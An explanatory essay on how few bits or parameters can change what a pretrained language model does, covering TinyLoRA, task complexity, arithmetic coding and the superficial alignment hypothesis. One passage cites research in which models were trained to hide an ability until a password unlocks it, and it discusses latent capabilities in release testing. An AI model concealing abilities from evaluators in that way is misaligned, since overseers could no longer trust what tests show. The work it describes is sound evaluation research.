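# Specification cost and capability cost in steering pretrained models

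## What is the difference between specifying a behaviour and creating an ability?

Specification cost is the amount of information needed to get a particular model to show a particular behaviour, while capability cost is what it takes to build the underlying ability in a system that lacks it. For current models the two can differ by many orders of magnitude, and it is easy to mistake a tiny change with a large effect for evidence of a low capability cost when it is evidence of a low specification cost.

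In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) added sixteen parameters (adjustable numbers) to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that already has about seven billion, and trained only those sixteen. The share of problems the model solved on GSM8K, a standard test of grade-school math word problems, rose from about 65% to about 78%. At 16 bits each, the sixteen numbers take up 32 bytes, which is less than half a line of text. The technique comes from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026).

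An untrained network shows no comparable improvement. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) worked with Olmo3-7B, a model of similar size whose training data and code are public. They tried to get GSM8K answers from a version whose numbers were still random, using prompts, training examples and added numbers of various sizes. The best score was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% when they used the same methods after the network's main training. They did not try the sixteen-number change on the random network, but it is fairly safe to infer that it would fail, since much larger changes got no further than 1.1%.

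### Weights, prompts and training

A language model is a network of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by always taking the most likely, then appends it to the text and runs the network again.

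That choice matters for the sixteen-number example, where the rise from 65% to 78% is for random draws. When the software always took the most likely token, the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B already solved 88% of the problems, and the sixteen numbers added half a point. So the sixteen numbers seem mostly to have brought the model's random draws closer to what it could already do. The method also does not work everywhere. With up to four such numbers, Kulkarni and colleagues changed the scores of comparable models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families by at most 1.9 points.

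Pretraining turns random weights into useful ones by repeatedly adjusting them to give a higher probability to the token that comes next in a huge collection of text. For Olmo3-7B, that collection was 5.93 trillion tokens, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert to 23.7 terabytes. Post-training then turns the model into something people can use by training it to follow instructions and work through problems. For the Olmo3 family, this took 45 billion tokens, or 180 gigabytes, which is less than a hundredth of the pretraining data.

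There are several ways to steer a pretrained model. A prompt is text that the user gives the model. It changes no weights and has an effect only while it stays in the model's input. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. An adapter is a small set of trainable numbers added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. The most common kind, LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), needs millions of numbers for a model of this size. The sixteen-number adapter needs so few because every layer of the network shares the same sixteen, and each one scales a fixed, randomly chosen pattern of changes.

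To set those dials, Kulkarni and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a checkable reward. The model writes several solutions to a problem. A program compares each final answer with the known one and scores it 1 or 0. Training then shifts the adjustable numbers so that the solutions which scored 1 become more probable. A widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), grades each attempt against the others on the same problem:

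advantage of attempt j = (score of attempt j − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails, every score equals the mean, so the numerator of each advantage is zero and the attempts provide no learning signal. An untrained network produces random tokens, so all its attempts fail on almost every problem.

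*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) cites a more general proof by Davis and Recht that popular reinforcement learning algorithms help only where the model already succeeds a non-trivial part of the time. The paper's own measurements are consistent with this. In four pairs of models, compared before and after reinforcement learning, the most likely next token differed at only about 1 to 4% of positions. At those positions, the new model's most likely token had almost always been among the old model's top five.

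### Bits and codelengths

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Ten such choices distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, so if a model already had 1,024 equally likely behaviours, ten bits would be enough to specify any one of them.

Options are rarely equally likely. In general, an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome with probability p, and this number is called the outcome's codelength. With p = 1/1,024 this gives ten bits again. A behaviour that the model shows half the time takes one bit to specify, a behaviour with one chance in a million takes about 20, and a behaviour that is certain needs none.

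The seven billion weights that hold the model's stock of behaviours take 7 × 10⁹ × 16 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits to store at 16 bits each, or 14 gigabytes. This is about eleven billion times the ten bits needed to choose a behaviour. The storage figure only roughly measures the information in the weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues shrank Olmo3-7B by about a fifth with ordinary zip compression, and a better scheme might shrink it further. The weights also hold a great deal unrelated to any one behaviour. But correcting for such things doesn't come close to closing a gap of ten orders of magnitude.

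Ten bits are enough only because the sender and receiver share the list of 1,024. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with two people, Alice and Bob, who hold identical copies of a model. Bob has a set of questions, and Alice wants to send him the correct answers. She encodes each answer using the probabilities that the model assigns, so an answer with probability one half takes one bit, and an answer with probability one in a thousand takes about ten. After each answer, both train their copies in the same way, so the copies stay identical. The whole transmission is short if the model was good at the questions from the start, but the same answers take far more bits to send if Alice and Bob start with an untrained network.

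Pretraining also minimizes codelength, because its loss is the average codelength of the correct next token. A model that predicts text well can therefore compress it. Rewards can be measured in bits too. A score of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, as Morris and colleagues observe in their comparison of training methods. A score that is certain to be 0 carries none, so an untrained network that always fails gets no information from its score.

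### Two costs for one behaviour

Specification cost is the number of bits needed to get a given model to show a given behaviour at a given level of performance. The number is meaningful only when all three are stated. Changing the model alone can change it enormously. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed about five million bits to bring the pretrained Olmo3-7B to its best GSM8K score, counting the prompt, examples or adapter and the code to apply them. For the post-trained version, anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Its post-training data included GSM8K's own practice problems, which may explain part of the drop. The level of performance matters too, because the last few points of accuracy can take more bits than all the earlier ones.

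This definition doesn't require the model to have the ability already. If the model lacks it, the message has to supply whatever is missing and so needs more bits. The definition also excludes the search cost, which is the computation and feedback used to find a message or update that works. This can be large even when the result is only a few bytes long.

Capability cost is the data, information and computation needed to create an ability in a system that lacks it. These are measured in different units, and no single number summarizes them. Capability cost is also hard to divide among abilities. Olmo3-7B learned French as well as arithmetic from its 23.7 terabytes of training text, and no one can say how much of that text was needed for arithmetic. Vergara-Browne and colleagues face a version of this problem. To state how much information about a task a model contains, they would have to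 know the length of the shortest program that does the task without a model, which they found too difficult to estimate. The evidence on specification cost is much firmer than the evidence on capability cost, because a message that produces the desired behaviour at least sets an upper limit on the number of bits needed to specify it.

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model already has or teach it a new one. A latent capability is an ability that a model does not show by default but shows after a small intervention, and bringing it out is called elicitation. Teaching supplies task structure that the model lacked. A test score from before training cannot distinguish the two cases because, as Donoway and colleagues note, a latent ability and an absent one can look identical from outside. The amount of information that the model absorbs during training is a better guide. According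 to *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, a few bits in a single example can unlock much of a model's best performance when the ability is latent. Teaching a model to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information.

### Advisor and executor

The same puzzle arises whenever one person or system, here called the advisor, only sends a message and another, the executor, receives it and does the task. Someone who types a prompt is an advisor to the model, and a model that answers a chemist's question is an advisor to the chemist.

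Suppose an executor fails without a short message from an advisor and succeeds with it. The advisor may be powerful, since it found the few words that worked among all the messages it could have sent. It is also possible that the message only selected something the executor could already do, in which case a much weaker advisor might have served as well.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models to hide an ability until a password reveals it. The password only specifies the behaviour, so the person who types it needs no skill at the hidden task. A message can also supply an ability that the executor lacks. Suppose an executor wants to find the two primes whose product is a very large number. Searching for them might take a lifetime. If an advisor sends one of the primes, a few hundred digits long, an executor who can already divide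 needs only one division to get the other.

How we interpret such cases matters for safety. Some proposals for safe AI rely on systems that only give advice and leave every action to people or other machines, so their safety depends on how much a message can bring about. If the effect of advice comes mainly from the advisor's power, we should measure and restrict the advisor. If it comes mainly from what the people or machines acting on the advice can already do, an unchanged advisor could have larger effects because they have become more capable.

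The distinction also matters when deciding whether to release a model. A model that could do something dangerous if prompted in the right way poses a different risk from one that lacks the ability. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with limited resources may be able to draw out a latent capability, while the barrier to teaching a new one is higher and more predictable. This matters for testing because people have sometimes drawn out latent capabilities long after a model's release, as Hofstätter and colleagues note.

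## How is the cost of specifying a behaviour measured?

The usual starting point is Kolmogorov complexity, which Andrey Kolmogorov introduced in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it and stops. A million digits that repeat 01 have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than one that lists them all.

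The conditional form, K(y | z), is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given z as input. Suppose y is a novel and z is the same novel with one misprint. Printing the novel without z might take a million bits. With z, the program only has to specify the misprint's position and the correct letter, which takes about 25 bits plus a little code. Specification cost has the same form, with a pretrained model in place of z.

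Neither version quite fits a task such as grade-school arithmetic. Kolmogorov complexity is defined for one fixed string, but the number of possible word problems is unlimited. It also requires a program to reproduce the string exactly, whereas a program that solves 90% of problems is useful and may be far shorter than one that solves them all. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore replaced the string with a task and exact reproduction with a target score.

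### Task complexity

In their definition, a task T consists of a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs and a scoring function S. For grade-school arithmetic, the inputs and outputs are pieces of text, and one possible input is "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?" The scoring function returns 1 if the answer is "five" and 0 if it is wrong. The score of a program P is its average result over the distribution:

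score_T(P) = average of S(x, P(x)) over inputs x drawn from p

Here the score is the share of problems that P gets right. The average covers every problem that could come up, so a short program that only lists the answers to a hundred known problems would score close to zero. In practice, Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate the score on a finite set of test problems and build their programs from separate training examples.

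The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

C(T_δ) = min { length of P : score_T(P) ≥ δ }

C(T_90%) is the length of the shortest program, written from scratch, that solves 90% of the problems. The program would have to parse English, work out which operations each story calls for and do the arithmetic. Nobody knows how long it would be, but it would presumably be very long. The complexity can't fall as δ rises, because any program that solves 90% of the problems also meets a target of 80%.

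The conditional version gives the program access to a model's weights, written θ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score_T(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

Now the program can pass each problem to the model, so it only needs to contain what raises the model's score from its default level to 90%. If the model already solves 90% of problems from the bare question, a few lines of code are enough. The specification cost is defined exactly as the length of the shortest such program.

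The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

In a hypothetical example, if the shortest program from scratch took ten billion bits and the shortest program with access to the model took 5,000, the model would contain almost all of the ten billion bits. The difference between the two lengths is never negative, because a program with access to the model doesn't have to use the weights. It also can't exceed the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights by more than a small constant, because a program from scratch could include a compressed copy of the model. For Olmo3-7B, zip compression gives an upper limit of about 11 gigabytes.

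### Arithmetic coding

Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the bits in a prompt by compressing it with the same model that will receive it. They use arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain how it works with a language model in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. The coder turns the whole prompt into a single number between 0 and 1. It divides that interval into one piece for each token in the vocabulary, each as wide as the probability the model gives that token. It keeps the piece for the actual first token, divides that piece according to the model's probabilities for the second token, and continues to the end of the prompt. Any number in the last piece identifies the prompt.

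Take the prompt "Show your work" and suppose that each word is one token. The probabilities here are made up:

| Token | Probability given the text so far | Interval kept | Bits (−log₂ p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show | 0.01 | 0.60 to 0.61 | 6.64 |
| your | 0.25 | 0.604 to 0.6065 | 2.00 |
| work | 0.50 | 0.60475 to 0.606 | 1.00 |

The order in which the coder lists the tokens determines each interval's position, but only the width affects the number of bits needed. The last interval is 0.01 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.00125 wide, and −log₂ 0.00125 is 9.64, the sum of the last column. The coder then needs enough binary digits to identify a point inside the interval. The eleven digits 10011010111 are enough, since every binary fraction that starts with them lies between 0.60498 and 0.60547. Rounding up to whole digits adds less than two bits to a message of any length, and a marker for the end of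 the message adds a few more. Ordinary text storage, at eight bits per character, would take 112 bits.

To decode the number, the receiver runs the same model and divides the interval into the same pieces. The number is about 0.605, between 0.60 and 0.61, so the first token is "Show". The receiver adds "Show" to the model's input, divides the interval again to find "your", then does the same for "work".

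The cost of a prompt therefore depends on how predictable its words are to this particular model. A network with random weights would assign about equal probability to each of the 128,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary of SmolLM3, another open model, so each token would take about 17 bits and the three-word prompt about 51. Under a trained model, a string of gibberish would take at least as many bits per token, even if it worked well as a prompt.

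Delétang and colleagues measured this kind of compression using the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2. It reduced the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia to 8.9% of their original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip. Counting the model's weights as part of the compressed file raised Llama 2's figure to about 1,409%. Only someone who already has the model can decompress the file without the weights, and C(T_δ | θ) likewise treats the model as given.

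### Prompts, examples and adapters as programs

People usually measure prompts in words, training sets in examples and adapters in parameters. To compare them, Vergara-Browne and colleagues write each one as a Python script plus a data file, and add up the bits in both. The script loads the pretrained model, applies the change and runs the resulting model on the test questions.

For a prompt, the file contains the compressed text. The script decompresses it and puts it in front of every question. The prompts tested contained worked examples, and some also included an explanation of the task.

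When training examples are used to steer the model, the file contains a compressed selection from a larger training set. As with Alice and Bob, the script decompresses a batch of examples, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to decompress the next batch. Later examples tend to take fewer bits because the model gets better at predicting them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues added up the codelengths instead of writing out the compressed files. The two methods give nearly the same total.

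The cost of specifying a behaviour with an adapter is the number of bits needed to store the adapter's trained numbers, not counting the data used to train them. In a LoRA adapter, a layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs needs r × (d_in + d_out) numbers, where the rank r sets how complicated the change can be. At rank 1, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs 8,192 numbers, or 131,072 bits at 16 bits each. Bayesian-LoRA, a variant, also learns how many numbers to use and how precisely to store them. At two bits per number, the same layer would take 16,384 bits.

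A program that stores examples can change every weight in the model without storing any weights, because it recalculates the changes each time it runs. In 2024, Liu and colleagues compressed the difference between a model before and after fine-tuning to about one bit per weight and took this as a sign of how little fine-tuning adds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues think this figure still overstates how much information fine-tuning adds. For SmolLM3, which has three billion weights, one bit per weight comes to 3 × 10⁹ bits. Their largest training set, for GSM8K, takes up about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so storing the data takes about a hundredth as many bits as storing the weight changes.

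### How far to trust the numbers

No procedure can compute, in general, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could compute this length, the Kolmogorov complexity, for any string. A slightly longer program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This is a contradiction, because no program shorter than a million bits can print that string. Task complexity is uncomputable in general for the same reason, since printing a particular string is itself a task.

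Every measured figure is therefore an upper bound, because it is the length of the shortest program found so far. It also leaves out the computation spent on finding that program. A low figure is solid evidence of a low specification cost, but a high one may only mean that nobody has found the short program yet. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to improve on their own bounds by combining two methods in a program that stored a few batches of examples and a few numbers to weight the update from each batch. This didn't produce shorter programs, and they could not tell whether their bounds were already tight or the idea was poor. They also did not try adapters as small as the 13-parameter one of Morris and colleagues, so shorter programs may well exist for models that respond to such adapters.

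The figures also depend on what counts as part of the machine. Vergara-Browne and colleagues include the Python interpreter and all its software libraries in the machine and leave them out of the count. They admit that someone could abuse this rule by hiding the whole program in a library, though they did not do so themselves. The convention is sensible, since anyone who runs a language model already has these libraries.

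According to the invariance theorem, switching from one general-purpose machine to another changes any complexity by at most a constant that depends on the two machines and not on the task. The constant is roughly the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other, so it matters little for a program of several gigabytes but can be decisive for a short one. *LT^2C^2*, a 2013 paper on the complexity of short sequences, describes the extreme case, which is that for any sequence there is a machine on which it has minimal complexity. One could likewise design a machine with a one-bit command that inserts "Show your work" in front of every question.

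In these experiments, such overheads run to thousands of bits. The script that applies a prompt takes 3,704 bits, so the eleven-bit prompt above would count as a program of about 3,715 bits. A script that only passes the bare question to the model takes 2,952 bits. The script for ordinary LoRA takes 8,376 bits, while the one for the more elaborate Bayesian-LoRA takes only 2,080, presumably because it leaves more of the code to a library. A figure of a few hundred bits therefore means little until we know what it excludes. Comparing two prompts that use the same script is safer, because the script's length cancels out.

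The most serious gap is that Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not estimate C(T_δ), the complexity without a model, so they have no measurement of I(T_δ; θ) either. Finding a program from scratch would not solve the problem, since it would give only another upper bound, and the difference between two upper bounds does not bound the true difference. Showing that a model contains a lot of information about arithmetic would require showing that no short program can do arithmetic problems without it. The failure to get more than 1.1% out of an untrained network suggests this but does not prove it, because the search may have missed such a program.

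This limits one proposed use. If I(T_δ; θ) is low for a dangerous task, then publishing the model's weights does not make the task much easier, which would be useful to know before a release. At present only C(T_δ | θ) can be estimated, and a low value could mean either that the model supplies most of what the task needs or that the task was simple to begin with.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

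Vergara-Browne and colleagues developed these definitions to settle an argument about post-training. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. "Alignment" here means turning a model into a helpful assistant. If the hypothesis is right, a few examples should be enough to align a model.

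They tested this by fine-tuning a version of LLaMA with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples. They selected 750 of these from existing sources, mostly online forums and how-to articles, and wrote the other 250 by hand. Human judges compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. The judges rated its answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer it to Alpaca 65B, the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

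*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reached similar conclusions with prompts alone. It found that worked examples, together with rough hints about the content of an answer, can make a base model (one with no post-training) respond much as a post-trained model does. The base model's responses were as close to those of post-trained models as the post-trained models' responses were to each other. But the hints also contain information, so a count in bits would have to include them.

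The original hypothesis does not define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format", so the two sides could read it differently. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate it in terms of program length. They call a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, meaning that b bits are enough for it to reach score δ. Their version of the hypothesis is that pretrained models reach a fairly high δ with a fairly small b on many complex tasks of practical interest. Few examples, small adapters and short prompts all support this in the same way, because each is a method of finding a short program.

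The critics' main evidence is that performance keeps improving with more training. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a fitted constant unrelated to the b above. Doubling the accuracy therefore takes 2^b times as many examples, or 32 times as many if b were 5. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. They concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

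They also compared two versions of Llama-3 8B, one fine-tuned on the 1,000 LIMA examples and the other on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged which answers were better, it chose the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version 0.24% of the time. Under task complexity, pleasing a judge and getting the right answer are different tasks because they have different scoring functions. A thousand general examples can be enough to please the judge but far too few to teach the model to answer correctly.

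In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) classified knowledge as superficial if a change to the model's last layer could capture it, since that layer only converts the network's internal results into scores for each token. They trained this layer in two Llama 2 base models to imitate the post-trained versions. The change reproduced all of the improvement on tests of safety and toxicity, and on average 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain on grade-school math. In one remaining failure, the altered model set out a bakery bill correctly, step by step, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

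Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the same method on Olmo3-7B and found that it gave neither short programs nor high scores. The last layer is very large. In the smaller of the two Llama 2 models, it has about 131 million numbers, which take 2.1 billion bits to store at 16 bits each. A change to one layer can therefore take far more information to specify than a prompt that affects how the whole network behaves. Chen and colleagues' result locates some of the effects of post-training, but does not measure how many bits it takes to produce them.

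In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, revised in September 2026, Lambert (2025) accepts that much of post-training is elicitation but considers the hypothesis wrong. He compares a base model to the chassis of a racing car, and notes that a good team can make the car much faster over a season. A later version of OLMoE, a small open model, averaged 48 on several benchmarks, up from 35, and almost all the changes were to its post-training. Lambert objects to calling such gains superficial. Reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, and its scores then rise on many other reasoning tests.

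Lambert also points to the growing amount of computation involved. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, took 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining, and the share has grown in newer models. He now expects the elicitation view to hold only for lighter post-training. An earlier version of his argument, Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, took the success of reinforcement learning as the best evidence for elicitation, because a few thousand problems did more than millions of worked solutions. The processor figures count against the idea that post-training takes little computation, but they don't measure how many bits it adds, because a long search can end in a result that takes few bits to specify.

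The reply to the critics is that a specification cost is meaningful only at a stated level of performance. If a thousand examples bring a model to one score and ten thousand bring it to a higher one, the two results are points on the same curve and don't conflict. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a short program took Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on GSM8K, and that much longer ones hardly improved on that. Consistent with this, *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in experiments with a model of about one billion weights, a minimal set of examples was enough to teach the form of an answer, while reinforcement learning improved the reasoning.

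This reply is convincing, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't specify how small b or how high δ must be, because they see no principled way to choose the thresholds. Their version also doesn't directly answer the original question of where an ability came from. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 100 news events from after its training data ended, and its accuracy on direct questions about them rose from 8% to 65%. The model can't have learned those facts in pretraining, yet together they would probably fit into a kilobyte or two. A short program can therefore add new information as well as bring out what the model already learned. Donoway and colleagues developed excess description length, a measure of what a model absorbs from its training data, partly to distinguish between these two effects.

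## How little information has been enough to change what a model does?

The first measurements of this kind counted numbers, not bits. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018), Li, Farkhoor and colleagues trained a short list of numbers, z, in place of a network's full set of weights. A random matrix P spread the effect of these few numbers over the whole network:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

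θ₀ is the starting weights and θ is the final weights. For a network with a million weights and a z of 100 numbers, P has a million rows and 100 columns. Li and colleagues drew P before training and never adjusted it, so training could reach only a small subset of possible networks. They made z longer until the network reached 90% of its usual score, and called that length the intrinsic dimension of the task. A network with about 200,000 weights needed about 750 numbers to recognize handwritten digits.

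Those networks started from random weights. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used a pretrained model for θ₀. With RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with hundreds of millions of weights, training about 200 numbers was enough to reach 90% of the full fine-tuning score on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. However, about two-thirds of the pairs in that test do mean the same thing, so a model that always answers yes already gets most of that score. Two trends are more informative than this result. The intrinsic dimension fell as pretraining went on, and it tended to be lower in larger models.

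*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced prompt tuning, which trains part of the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers before processing it. Prompt tuning puts a few extra lists in front of the user's text and adjusts them by training, so they need not correspond to real words. This roughly matched full fine-tuning on a set of language tests with the largest version of the T5 model, which has 11 billion weights, but fell well short with small versions. A trained prompt of five lists for the largest model contains 20,480 numbers.

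*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper also led by Donoway, uses a better yardstick than a percentage of the final score. It subtracts what the model could do beforehand:

share of gap recovered = (score after small update − score before) / (score after full fine-tuning − score before)

Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fits the relationship. As an illustration, a logistic curve on a logarithmic scale that passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000 would give 5% at one parameter and 81% at 1,000. The first few hundred parameters recover much of the gap, and the last few percentage points require many more. The same pattern held across several kinds of task and several model families, including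 reasoning models.

### Thirteen numbers

The smallest updates so far come from TinyLoRA, which Morris and colleagues used to train 13 numbers. Most of Qwen2.5-7B's computation uses 196 large weight matrices, seven in each of its 28 layers. TinyLoRA changes all of them in the following steps.

TinyLoRA first uses singular value decomposition to split each matrix W into simple patterns, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. It keeps only the strongest r patterns, usually two, and writes them as UΣVᵀ, where V holds the input directions, U the output directions and Σ the strengths.

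An earlier method, LoRA-XS, inserts a small r × r matrix R between these parts and trains only R. This remixes the strongest patterns, so that an input which used to trigger one of them now also triggers a little of the other. With r = 2, R has four numbers. TinyLoRA cuts this further by building R from fixed random matrices P₁, P₂ and so on, and training only the amount v of each:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

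Suppose there is just one random matrix, with rows (0.5, −1.2) and (0.3, 0.8), and training sets v₁ to 0.1. Then R has rows (0.05, −0.12) and (0.03, 0.08). With a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the same method slightly shifts nearly all of the 16.8 million weights, although training set only one number.

The last step is to share one v among several matrices. If each group of 16 matrices shares one number, 196 matrices need 13 numbers. At 16 bits each, these take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

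Morris and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, and trained it on GSM8K's practice problems. Training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised its score on the test problems from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Even a single number added about 4 points. With supervised training on worked solutions, 13 numbers gave 83% and 120 gave 84%. Supervised training needed at least a million numbers to work well. The 13 numbers take up 208 bits, but that count excludes the graded attempts used to find them.

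They attribute the difference to the many details in a worked solution, such as its wording and layout, that don't affect whether the answer is right. Supervised training pushes the model to reproduce every token, so a tiny adapter uses up its capacity on these details. Reinforcement learning provides only a score, and over many attempts the irrelevant details average out.

A later experiment casts some doubt on this. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained TinyLoRA adapters by on-policy distillation, in which the model with the small adapter writes its own solution and a stronger teacher model grades every token. This provides far more information than one score per attempt, so if the explanation above is right, it should suit a tiny adapter badly. But it gave rewards about 10% higher than plain reinforcement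 learning with the same number of training steps. In both successful methods, the model learns from its own attempts rather than from someone else's text. Morris and colleagues also mention this as a possible factor, and I would put more weight on it than they do.

Akgül and colleagues found that the gains from reinforcement learning also take little data to copy. They trained ordinary LoRA adapters on 100 randomly chosen problems to imitate models trained with reinforcement learning. In all four pairs of models they tested, the imitating model's accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, matched that of the model it copied. These adapters were much larger than TinyLoRA's, at 0.27 to 0.49% of the model's parameters.

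Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of peak performance, which fits the earlier findings on intrinsic dimension and prompt tuning. Morris and colleagues suggest that models with trillions of weights may need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same result, and training fewer than five hardly improved them.

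Kulkarni and colleagues trained even fewer numbers, using the base model Qwen2.5-7B. Instead of reinforcement learning, they used a search that tries different values and models how the score depends on them. With random sampling, the base model solved 43.5% of the MATH-500 problems. Training one number added 5.8 percentage points and training four added 10.3, compared with 28.5 for a LoRA adapter with 81 million numbers. Four numbers, or 64 bits, were therefore enough for about a third of the adapter's improvement.

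TinyLoRA failed on Llama and Mistral models even though a large LoRA adapter raised their GSM8K scores by about 19 points, which shows that they had room to improve. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that none of the random patterns available to TinyLoRA was useful for these models. A small update can express only a few changes, so it can work only if one of them happens to be useful.

Nearly all of this work concerns mathematics. An exception is *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026), which applies TinyLoRA to a robot-control model with seven billion weights. The aim is to change how high the robot holds an object while carrying it, using between a handful and a few hundred numbers. The model has already learned to carry objects, so the adapter only has to adjust how it carries them.

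### Short prompts

Vergara-Browne and colleagues obtained similar results without Qwen models, and their shortest programs mostly left the weights unchanged. They took models straight from the main stage of pretraining. These models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems by default, and a 4,358-bit program raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 0 to 100 score for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference.

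Most of those bits are Python code. If both programs used prompts, as the shortest ones generally did, the script accounts for 3,704 bits of each. That leaves about 650 bits for the arithmetic prompt and 290 for the translation prompt. Llama 2 compressed Wikipedia at a rate that would fit about 400 characters into 290 bits, enough for a sentence or two with translations. That is too little text to learn French from, so the prompt can only have shown the model that a French translation should come next and what it should look like.

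Higher scores required much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as long as the program that scored six points lower. SmolLM3 kept improving on the same test until its program reached about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, stored training examples at intermediate lengths, and adapters at the longest.

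### A guarantee for new problems

An update that takes few bits also comes with a mathematical guarantee, which was the purpose of Zhu and colleagues' work. There are at most 2^C different updates of C bits. If C is small compared with the number of training problems, it is unlikely that any of these updates would do well on the training problems by luck and then fail on new ones. For tasks with a score of 0 or 1, their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

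accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − (1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

Here m is the number of training problems and n is the number of attempts at each. For their mathematics adapter, C was 7,726 bits, m was 456,285, n was 64 and δ was 0.05, so the formula deducts about 8.6 percentage points. They estimated the accuracy on a sample of 4,096 problems, which requires deducting another 2.2 points. With an update of ten million bits, the first deduction would exceed 300 points, making the guarantee worthless.

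To get C this low, Zhu and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train a teacher with an ordinary LoRA adapter. They then distilled it into a TinyLoRA adapter for Qwen3.5-4B with 16 numbers for each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in total, rounded every number to one of five values, and compressed the result. The adapters for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries took 3,426 to 7,987 bits and kept 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy.

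This shows that the adapters did more than memorize their training problems, at least for new problems of the same kind. The theorem limits how far accuracy can fall on those new problems. It would hold whether the adapter gave the model a new ability or brought out one it already had, so it doesn't support Zhu and colleagues' further conclusion that training gave the base model new capabilities.

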